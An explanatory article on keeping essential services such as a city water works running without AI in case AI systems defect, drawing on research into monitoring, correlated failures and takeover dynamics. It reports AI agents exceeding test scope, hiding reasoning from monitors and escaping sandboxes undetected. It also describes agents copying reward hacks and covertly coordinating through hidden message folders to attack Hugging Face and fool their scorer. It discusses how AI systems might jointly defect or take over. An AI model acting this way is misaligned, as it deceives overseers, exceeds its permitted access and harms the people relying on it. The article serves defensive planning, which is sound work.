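# Keeping defenses that work without AI in case AI systems turn against their users

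## What is a defense that works without AI?

A defense that works without AI is a way to keep an essential service going after the people who run it have lost their AI systems or decided to switch them off. It works on the same principle as a hospital's diesel generator, but the generator only has to cover a power outage, while the defense must also work when an AI system is still running and has begun to act against the people who rely on it.

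Much of the concern is about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, using software tools and writing code. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists critical national infrastructure among the high-stakes settings where such agents may operate.

An imaginary city water works cleans river water, pumps it to tanks on a hill and lets gravity push it through the mains. The computers that control the pumps, valves and chlorine dosing are its operational technology (OT), as distinct from the office computers that handle email and bills. Control room staff monitor and operate distant equipment through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. The water works also uses two AI systems. One schedules the pumps to fill the tanks while electricity is cheap. The other defends the network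 and can lock accounts or cut connections without asking anyone. Armed forces have similar arrangements. The one with the highest stakes is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, sensors and links through which warnings arrive and launch orders go out.

### Misalignment and defection

An AI system is misaligned when the goals it in effect pursues differ from the ones its developers or users intended. Developers train modern models by rewarding good outputs rather than by programming goals directly, so a model may learn to pursue something that merely tended to accompany the reward. If developers rewarded the pump scheduler for low electricity bills, it might learn to run the tanks emptier than the operators want, and also to avoid raising the alerts that would prompt them to step in.

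The scheduler in that story need not be conscious or dislike anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that more resources, continued operation and greater freedom of action can help a system finish almost any task, so a system may come to favor them without any hostility. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and does not follow for every capable AI.

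A misaligned AI system may defect. It defects when it stops serving the people who entrusted it with a task, by refusing the task, sabotaging it or acting against them. At the water works, the scheduler could stop producing schedules, and the network defender could leave the network open to an intruder or lock the operators out of the control room. A misaligned system might never defect, because the occasion never comes up or because the misalignment concerns something trivial.

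*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes a related distinction between adversarial loss of control, where an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental loss of control, which includes people depending on AI for so long that they lose survival skills or cannot agree to switch it off. Defection is adversarial, but a society that has already lost control accidentally will have little to fall back on when an AI system defects.

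In an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes other incidents involving AI systems from the same year. Agents inside OpenAI spent several days gaining unauthorized access to computers at OpenAI and at the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Google's Gemini broke out of an outside firm's test environment and hacked several companies.

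In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the incidents involving its Claude models to poor operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the Claude cases are weak evidence about how a deployed product would behave at a utility. They also look more like overzealousness than revolt. The OpenAI case comes closer to defection, because the agents broke into systems belonging to the company running them.

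### Why nobody can yet verify alignment

An engineer can verify a float valve by testing each of its few possible states, and the valve's behavior does not depend on whether anyone is inspecting it. To verify an AI system's alignment in the same sense, someone would have to establish that it will keep serving its users in situations nobody has tested.

Behavioral tests do not establish that an AI system won't turn against its users. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. Models can also recognize that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2's reasoning touched on whether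 it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of AISI's work. If a system suspects it is being tested, its good behavior is only modest evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Developers respond by combining many pieces of evidence into one argument. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is a detailed example. In it, the company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed), that the misalignment it knows about should cause little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior without the company knowing is very unlikely. If that last judgment is wrong, Anthropic rates it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The company also says the whole argument could fail if covert capabilities are stronger than it believes, if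 models recognize evaluations more often than it believes, or if relevant abilities change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic raised its overall rating for this risk from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

Outsiders have so far had only limited means of checking such an argument. Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this one in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers working this way can test the company's reasoning, but they have to take its evidence largely on trust. Anthropic's claim about covert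 capabilities is especially relevant to anyone planning a water works, since if a system is safe partly because it cannot yet do much harm unnoticed, that assurance may weaken with every upgrade.

If nobody can certify an AI system in advance, people might still be able to monitor it while it works. AISI defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the monitor is typically a second advanced AI that reads the first one's actions and the reasoning text in which the first one plans them. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), states that alignment is not solved and that developers cannot yet guarantee intended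 behavior. It also reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

According to 凤凰网科技's account, AISI had models answer mathematics problems without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't check reasoning the model doesn't write down. In the same account, recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

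AISI also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, which limits what a program can access, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of its runs, so if refusals were spread evenly, it escaped without setting off an alarm in about one run in six. AISI was testing a pre-release version with safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to plan, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

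Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, similarly argues from the policy side that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. All of this means that the operators of the water works cannot get a guarantee against defection from the developer, the evaluator or the monitor, so they have reason to ask what they would do without the system. It does not mean that defection is likely at any particular utility.

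### What a fallback has to specify

A fallback keeps an essential function going, usually at a lower level, after the normal system is lost or switched off. Saying "we can always go to manual" is not enough, because a plan that someone could build and test must specify which function it keeps going, the minimum level of service, how long it must last, and what it may depend on.

In an emergency, the water works must keep delivering disinfected water under pressure to taps and hydrants. Cheap electricity and prompt billing can wait, so the plan doesn't preserve the scheduler's cost savings.

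Minimum service is the lowest level of a function that people can live with for a stated time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the city's 200,000 people normally use 200 liters each per day, or 40,000 cubic meters in all, and that its hill tanks hold 20,000. If the pumps stop, full tanks last half a day. If the city can get by on 50 liters per person, hospitals included, daily demand falls to 10,000 cubic meters and the same tanks last two days. The pumps also need to move only a quarter as much water, which a few people with hand switches might manage, though they could never reproduce the AI's full schedule. Setting this minimum does more than anything else to make a fallback feasible, and it is a political decision as much as an engineering one, because someone has to tell residents to give up uses such as watering lawns.

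The defense may also have to last longer than a backup built for storms. A storm emergency ends when the power company repairs the lines, but after an AI defects, operators first have to find out what it did and whether any of it is still in place. Gruetzemacher argues that responders must eliminate the threat before they relax containment, since otherwise they restore the conditions that came before it, and warns that an adversarial system might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. A 48-hour backup could therefore run out long before anyone is willing to switch the AI back on. Planning for weeks seems more sensible, though nobody has the experience to say how many.

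A fallback that works without AI can still depend on other things. The hand-operated pumps at the water works need electricity, chlorine deliveries, telephones and staff who can reach the site. An honest plan lists each of these and how long the works can do without it. It also considers whether an event that disables the AI at the water works could disable the power company's AI at the same time.

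Having such a plan also changes what leaders are willing to do. Gruetzemacher expects them to authorize an emergency shutdown more readily when they know the resulting harm will be manageable. If an operator suspects the network defender of sabotage but has no fallback, shutting it down would cause a water shortage, so the operator will probably be tempted to wait for better evidence.

### How free of AI is "AI-free"?

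People use "a defense that works without AI" to mean at least three things. The least demanding is that no AI acts while the fallback runs. For example, operators at the water works switch off both AI systems and work the pump switches themselves from a printed timetable. People usually mean this by an AI-free fallback, and it is enough if the AI vendor has an outage or the operators notice early that an AI has turned against them.

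A fallback that runs without AI may still have been partly made by the AI under suspicion. For example, the AI scheduler may have produced the timetable last spring, or an AI coding assistant may have written the software in the backup pump controller. A stricter standard therefore also rules out AI-made software and plans inside the fallback. This guards against sabotage that was in place before anyone became suspicious, but the standard is getting harder to meet as AI writes more of the world's code.

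One can also require that the fallback not depend on suppliers who need AI. Even if a human engineer wrote a water utility's timetable and the controller is thirty years old, the tap water will become unsafe if the chlorine manufacturer cannot plan its deliveries without an AI model. This matters most when many organizations switch off AI at the same time. A single utility can do little about it beyond stockpiling, because the dependence is in other businesses.

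The requirements are independent of each other. For example, a water treatment plant that stores a year's supply of chlorine but runs AI-written code in its controllers meets the supply standard and fails the standard on origins. So a claim that a backup is AI-free means little until the operator says which standard it meets.

### Falling back to an older model

A rival idea, which its supporters call safe fallback, is to replace the suspect AI with an older, weaker one that people trust more. The provider would prepare the switch in advance. If it received credible reports that its newest model was misbehaving, it would notify customers, route their requests to the older model and adjust the instructions to suit that model. Customers would call in human experts to support the older model. Once the provider had found and fixed the fault, it would restore the newer model. Regulators could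 require such arrangements much as they require backup power in hospitals.

Falling back on an older, less capable model has considerable advantages. The water works would keep most of its normal service, without rationing or having to find people who remember how to run the pumps. Network defense is harder to hand back to humans because intruders may also be using AI and will not slow down, so an old model may well do better than a tired analyst. People will also be more willing to make the switch if it causes little disruption. Anthropic's risk report lends the idea some support. If part of the case for the safety of current models is that they probably lack strong covert capabilities, a less capable model should be safer still, other things being equal.

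The older model may have the same fault as the newer one, because it usually comes from the same developer, who trained it on much of the same data by similar methods. Anthropic remarked that it had already described both of the alignment problems behind the 2026 incidents in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes alongside its models. This suggests, but does not prove, that such tendencies can persist from one model to the next. The two models may also share servers and passwords. The OpenAI agents that O'Keefe and Winter describe got into their own developer's systems, and the older model would also be running on its developer's systems. Shared weaknesses like these could bring down many AI defenders together.

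Even if the older model has a clean record, the operators need to know how likely it is to fail now that its successor has. They can't judge that without knowing what went wrong, and on the first day of an emergency they generally won't know. If the provider can trace the failure to one bad update, going back a version is quick and probably right. But while the cause is unknown, the older model is another AI system whose alignment nobody can verify, so the water works needs the printed timetable and people who can use it.

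## Why might all AI defenders fail at the same time?

A water utility that doubts its AI network defender could buy two more from other developers, instead of keeping an older model in reserve, and have the three watch one another. If one turns against the utility, the other two raise the alarm and lock it out. This works as long as the defenders fail separately, but not in a common-cause failure, where one cause disables several supposedly separate safeguards together, as when a flood disables a plant's main pumps and the backup pumps in the same basement.

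### Christiano's correlated automation failure

In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described how a whole society could end up exposed to such a failure. He expected people to rely more and more on AI systems to run companies, law enforcement and armies, without really understanding how the systems reach their decisions. Some of these systems might seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well. For a long time it would mostly behave, because useful systems tend to be given more responsibility. Now and then a system would fail badly and people would fix it.

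On this account, society eventually becomes so automated that it could not recover if many systems failed together. An influence-seeking system then has much less reason to cooperate. Christiano thought such a failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would malfunction, the disruption would put others in situations unlike anything in their training, and those would malfunction too. He found it hard to see how unaided people could withstand this without a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on the machines. Building AI-free fallbacks is more or less that effort.

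*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) explains why separate AI systems might turn against people at the same time. A system that defects alone achieves little, because other AI systems oppose it or alert people. If it expects the others to defect too, defecting becomes a reasonable bet. The dynamics resemble those of a coup. There is one equilibrium in which every system behaves and another in which none does, and a shock such as a war can cause a shift from the first to the second. So can a cascade, in which a few systems start acting strangely, human control looks weaker, and more systems join in.

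Christiano called these outcomes plausible, with a probability in the tens of percent, but not very likely. He also thought that if every deep-learning system had turned on people in early 2023, people would probably have been fine. That judgment applies less as more utilities and armies come to rely on AI.

AI defenders with the same flaw can fail together without coordinating. One early reply to the 2019 argument was that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe. The world's leaders could all launch coups on the same day, and it might be impossible to recover, but few people worry about this because the leaders have no good way to coordinate. This is a fair objection to the idea that AI systems would conspire, but it doesn't rule out a common-cause failure.

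### What a shared cause does to the odds

Reliability engineers, who estimate how often safety equipment fails in places such as nuclear plants, have a simple tool for this called the beta-factor model. It splits each component's failures into two kinds. A fraction β comes from causes that hit every component at once, and the rest comes from causes that hit only one. If there are n components and each fails with probability p in a year, then

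chance that all fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI defenders. Suppose each of the three defenders has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, β (the share of failures with a shared cause) is zero, and the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose β is 10%. The chance that a shared cause makes all three fail is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The chance that all three fail independently is 0.009 cubed, which is less than one in a million. The total is about one in a thousand, so the risk is about a thousand times higher even though each defender is as reliable as before.

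Nearly all of that risk is in the first term, which does not depend on n, so ten defenders would leave the water works with a risk of one in a thousand, just as three do. Making the defenders less alike helps, but halving β only halves the risk. To get the first term down to one in a million, the operators would need no more than one failure in ten thousand to have a shared cause.

Adding a backup that works without AI, such as the hand switches and the printed timetable, would cut the risk from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, even if the backup were so bad that it failed one time in ten when the operators needed it. In this model, no number of extra AI defenders could cut the risk that far.

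The calculation assumes that the backup fails independently of the AI defenders, so that it still fails only one time in ten in the years when all of them have failed. If a defecting AI had tampered with the switches beforehand, so that the backup failed half the time in those years, the risk would be one in two thousand. Operators have to engineer the backup's independence from the AI.

The model is crude, since a real shared cause might make two defenders fail but not the third. The 10% is also made up, and the model's result depends on it, so it matters how much AI systems have in common.

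### What AI systems have in common

The simplest reason is that the defenders may be copies of the same model. If a water utility, a power company and a hospital all run the same model, an input that triggers a flaw in one copy will probably trigger it in the others. A faulty update from the developer would also change every copy at about the same time.

AI defenders can also fail together because they depend on the same few suppliers, even when no model misbehaves. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026).

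Buying from several developers addresses much of this problem, but the developers have a lot in common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls different vendor labels weak evidence that systems are independent, because vendors train on overlapping public data, build on common base models and evaluate against the same tests.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong, since two good models will naturally agree on right answers. On one leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

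Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

Buyers want capable defenders, but more capable models tend to have more correlated errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) also reports this pattern in simulated financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Shared errors also weaken mutual supervision. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade another, the grader marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake itself.

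Agreement between pairs doesn't measure how often all the systems fail at once, which is what β describes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. On one set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models tested got the same 17 wrong, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models failed together predicted 2.1%. The excess suggests that some causes affect all the models at once, although the margin of error is wide with only 17 such problems.

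Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 students at two universities independently wrote the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Over a million test cases, most of the programs were very reliable, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because the students had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) gives the same specification to AI coding agents and argues that using several versions can still help, though less than it would if failures were independent.

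Taking a majority vote among AI-written programs reduces failures, but the benefit is disappointing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which a vote among three programs cut average failures from roughly 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found that voting delivered less than half the improvement it would if the models failed independently, and that no combination of models beat the best single one.

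These studies measured mistakes, not defection. Models could have the same blind spots in mathematics and still differ in whether they turn on their users. The closest thing to evidence about defection is an analysis of the methods meant to keep models loyal. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined which of seven general conditions could cause each of seven alignment techniques to fail.

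Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into how developers already train models. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judged that five of the seven conditions could each make all three fail. For example, they could fail if models learn early in training to fake good behavior, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses were expensive, and companies have little incentive to adopt them.

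Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and they base it on their reading of the literature rather than on experiments. Still, it gives some reason to think that three defenders from three developers behave well because of much the same methods. If so, a condition that makes those methods fail could affect all three.

### Agents that influence one another

AI systems can also become more alike after deployment by reading one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. In the basic setup, each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. The agent could honestly accept the failure or report the test, or it could cheat by writing code to trick the test, which the instructions forbade.

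Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions, and 94% of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, although that cheat was nearly always labeled as rejected.

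Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Every agent could see the code of six neighbors. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept the share to 12% after three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

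The models' weights, the numbers they learned in training, never changed during any of this. So a water works could test each defender alone before buying it, get three good results, and still see all three misbehave together. The reason to buy three was to have them watch one another, but that also gives bad behavior a way to spread between them.

These agents were cheating on a programming test, which is very different from sabotaging a city's water supply. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. The cheating also did not always last. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

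Nobody staged the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as an experiment on influence or planted the first offender. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed it from about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents left. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. Some of these agents looked for a way to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages by creating folders with the messages as their names.

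More than 50 agents were using this message board within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually used it. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and appointed coordinators. They mainly wanted to fool the program that would score them, and they attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find information there about how that program worked.

About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 active on the board while the attack was accelerating, over 90% joined, and they generally knew it was not allowed. One agent acknowledged this in its reasoning and then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." The investigators found only one agent that refused outright. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

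Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. Coordination may therefore be easier than Christiano's coup comparison implies, because that comparison assumes each system joins only if it expects to benefit.

The incident is weaker evidence about defenders from different developers, because all the agents ran on OpenAI models. About 95% were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The 90% figure covers only agents that had found the board, and most of the agents OpenAI launched never did. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of the behavior. Wijk and colleagues also had only six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read the transcripts.

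### Would some defenders stay loyal?

Many people instinctively think that AI systems from different companies won't all turn on their users at once, and there is decent evidence for this. In all 84 trials in which Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. Perez quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that Hugging Face's AI agents and security team detected and stopped the attack. So some AI defenders kept working for their owners while hundreds of other AI systems attacked.

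Timing also supports the optimists' view, because the one-in-a-million figure counted three failures in the same year even if they came months apart. If operators notice each failure and repair it within a week, three independent failures will almost never overlap. Early defections would also serve as warnings. Christiano agreed that small local failures could be a great source of evidence, but worried that developers might simply train models not to repeat the failures they caught. Models trained this way may learn never to misbehave, or they may learn to wait until misbehaving can succeed.

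Staggered defections also help only if somebody notices the first one. If the early defections go undetected for long enough, defenders that turn at different times can still end up disloyal together. Wijk and colleagues mention OpenAI's account that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. An agent that declines to take part is not much use to the operators if it tells nobody.

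Even if one of the three defenders stays loyal, the operators still have to work out which one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates this difficulty in a much less dangerous setting. At least one of the 15 models tested had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right only 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so a wrong answer could easily look like a consensus.

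A model's good record elsewhere also doesn't reliably predict how it will behave. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the reverse of the ranking in Vaid's own experiments. If two defenders at the water works accuse the third of sabotage, the operators may not know whether the saboteur is the third defender or the two accusers, and they need to keep the water running while they find out.

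## Against which AI threats would a fallback help?

The operators can keep the water running with hand switches, a printed timetable and people who can use both, without first working out which of their three defenders is giving false information. But this helps only if somebody notices that something is wrong and if removing the AI makes things better. Both conditions depend on what the AI is doing.

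### When AI breaks down or refuses to work

In the simplest case, the AI becomes unavailable because the vendor goes bankrupt, a data center burns down, or a government order takes the model off the market, as one did in June 2026. The pump schedules stop arriving, someone notices within the hour, and the operators turn to the timetable. Nobody is working against them, so they can trust their instruments and records. They could also rent another model. So an outage is a good reason to have a fallback, but a weak reason to require that it work without AI, unless every model goes down at once.

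If an AI scheduler refuses to work, the operators again see the schedules stop. But it may refuse at the worst moment, such as during a drought, and a replacement from the same developer may refuse for the same reason. If only the scheduler can open the valves, the operators also need a changeover switch that gives them control of the valves whether or not the scheduler cooperates. A fallback also lets them reject any conditions the scheduler sets for going back to work.

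### When AI sabotages openly

If the network defender locks the operators out and starts slamming valves shut, everyone will know at once that something is wrong. A fallback helps if the operators can disconnect the defender before it wrecks the equipment, because hand switches can't fix a burst main or a burned-out motor.

Disconnecting an AI from one plant is much easier than stopping it everywhere. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be stopped by unplugging one machine. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI set a goal of fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems, with one AI monitoring the reasoning of others. That should be quicker than waiting for a human, but the monitoring AI may share a weakness with the systems it monitors. The water works can't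 shut down the model and can only cut its own connections. This protects the pumps from orders sent over the network, but not from a power company whose AI has also turned against its users.

Defenders can notice an attack before they know who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American policy research organization, in which players acted as the US president's top security officials during a global cyberattack. The players learned only about a week into the story that rogue AI agents were behind the attack. A utility in that position would see the damage on the first day and might rely more heavily on its AI defender that week.

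### When AI sabotages quietly

A scheduler that turned against its users could do harm unnoticed by starting and stopping the pumps a little too often, so that they wear out early, or by keeping the tanks low before a dry spell. The screens would look normal every morning. Even a fallback in perfect order might be useless, because nobody would know to use it.

Ordinary faults also make sabotage harder to recognize. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the scheduler is sabotaging the works. The operators then find a pump that has worn out early. If sabotage makes that ten times as likely, the chance of sabotage rises only to about 1%. A second, independent oddity raises it to about 9%, a third to 50% and a fourth to 91%. After the first one or two, bad luck is still the more likely explanation. A competent saboteur would also limit the number of oddities,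 or alter the maintenance records so that the operators never see them.

Delay does more harm when sabotage is hidden than in an open attack, because the damage builds up and the saboteur has time to tamper with the fallback too, for example by feeding errors into the timetable. The parts of the fallback that run all the time are probably the most useful protection. A technician who tests the chlorine by hand every morning can discover that the computer's readings are false without suspecting anybody.

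### When AI attacks with weapons, robots or pathogens

In the threats discussed so far, an AI does harm through something people gave it control over, so taking back control is at least part of the solution. But an AI that directs armed drones or releases an engineered pathogen can harm people who never used it. Switching off the pump scheduler doesn't stop a drone from hitting the pumping station, and a crew with hand switches can't keep up with machines that attack many stations at once. A pathogen also keeps spreading after the AI that released it has shut down.

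The fallback would still keep people alive, since a city especially needs clean water and working hospitals during an epidemic. But it limits the damage without defending against the attack. It also needs healthy staff who can get to work, so a severe enough epidemic would disable it too.

Whether a fallback would help depends partly on how many people survive to use it. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, argues that an AI could not easily cause human extinction. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly hold that anyone predicting extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. They distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any realistic way to regain influence over their future. Scattered survivors with a fallback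 such as working pumps might escape extinction but still be disempowered.

### Costly recovery and impossible recovery

Gruetzemacher sorts such incidents by how hard it would be to regain control. If recovery is extremely costly, responders need a plan for containing the AI, removing it and rebuilding. If recovery is impossible, no response plan would help, and the only option is to work beforehand to make recovery possible, even if it would still be extremely costly.

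Gruetzemacher divides the containment of costly incidents into three classes, based on how much infrastructure responders have to shut down. The waterworks loses something different in each class.

| Class | What responders restrict | What the water works might lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility, such as one data center | One AI vendor |
| 1 | Groups of data centers, networks, autonomous robots | Both AI systems, remote control of pumps, perhaps telephones |
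| 2 | Power and production on a wide scale | All of these, plus grid electricity and chlorine deliveries |

Crews can follow the printed timetable in the first two classes as long as they can reach the pumps. In Class 2, the authorities have cut the power, so the timetable fails unless the works has generators and fuel. A plan that rules out AI but assumes grid power therefore doesn't cover the most serious incidents.

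Gruetzemacher's rule is that responders should move up a class only when the harm from an incident is about as large as the harm from containing it. When automated systems accidentally drive one another out of control, automatic circuit breakers can cut the connections and reset quickly, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. But when an AI is resisting, people have to authorize each step and keep it in place until they are confident that the threat is gone.

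The framework then calls for two kinds of resilience. One keeps recovery possible however capable the AI becomes. Gruetzemacher suggests that robots should stop unless they regularly receive cryptographic permission from equipment under human control, and that every large power plant should have a physical shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass. The other prepares food, medicine and power for a long shutdown so that people can survive containment. The timetable at the water works belongs to this second kind. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, so it offers little to an operator facing quiet sabotage.

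### Why a fallback makes people readier to switch AI off

A fallback may also prevent harm indirectly. Gruetzemacher expects leaders who have one to order a shutdown more readily. To stop an AI that has spread widely, they may have to shut down networks or power that people depend on, and they have to weigh the certain harm of doing so against a danger they are unsure of. If the shutdown would be a catastrophe, they will wait until they are nearly certain of the danger, and by then the AI may be too entrenched to remove.

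Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, warns that extreme measures against a rogue AI could do more harm than the AI itself. Vermeer expects an unprepared shutdown of the internet to disrupt industrial controls, finance, public safety, traffic control and the military. Exploding nuclear weapons in space to burn out electronics below with an electromagnetic pulse could cripple power grids, and other nuclear states might mistake it for a first strike. If the AI survived in shielded machines or backup copies, people would have destroyed the computers, communications and power they needed to fight it.

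The argument can be put as a formula. Let L be the loss if the AI is sabotaging the works and stays on, C the cost of switching it off, and p the chance that it is sabotaging. If switching off averts the whole loss, it is worth doing when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose sabotage would cost $100 million. Without a fallback, switching off the AI causes a water shortage that costs $60 million, so the operators should wait until the chance of sabotage reaches 60%. In the earlier example, that happens only with the fourth oddity. With a fallback, switching off costs $2 million, so the threshold drops to 2% and they should act after the second oddity. A fallback therefore helps somewhat even against quiet sabotage, because it lets people act on a suspicion they can't prove.

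Operators who switch the AI off whenever the chance reaches 9% will have about ten false alarms for every real one. This is still worthwhile financially, since eleven shutdowns at $2 million each would cost $22 million and avert one loss of $100 million, but a manager who has to explain the tenth false alarm may disagree. The formula also leaves out the vendor's profits, generals' fear of falling behind a rival, and other reasons to keep the AI on.

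A bipartisan bill in the US Congress would force technology companies to build off switches into AI systems. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the bill. Whatever the bill's merits, an off switch is of little use if the people in charge depend on the AI too much to turn it off.

### Could a fallback deter an AI?

Gruetzemacher's other indirect argument is that a fallback could deter an AI from trying to take control. If society would fall apart without AI, the AI can expect people to hesitate to switch everything off. A fallback makes the threat more credible, because people will probably carry it out if society can manage without AI. The AI is then less likely to succeed, and it may do better to go on cooperating.

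Christiano compares an AI revolt to a coup, in which each AI system defects only if it expects the others to. If enough essential services run on equipment that works without AI, such as hand-operated pumps, even a revolt by every AI system at once might fail, which gives each system less reason to defect.

Whether a fallback deters an AI depends on what the AI knows and wants. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and continued obedience at S. It attacks when q, its own estimate of the chance of success, is greater than S. An AI that expects to achieve some of its goals by working within the rules might have an S of 0.3. If a fallback lowers its q from 0.4 to 0.2, it keeps obeying.

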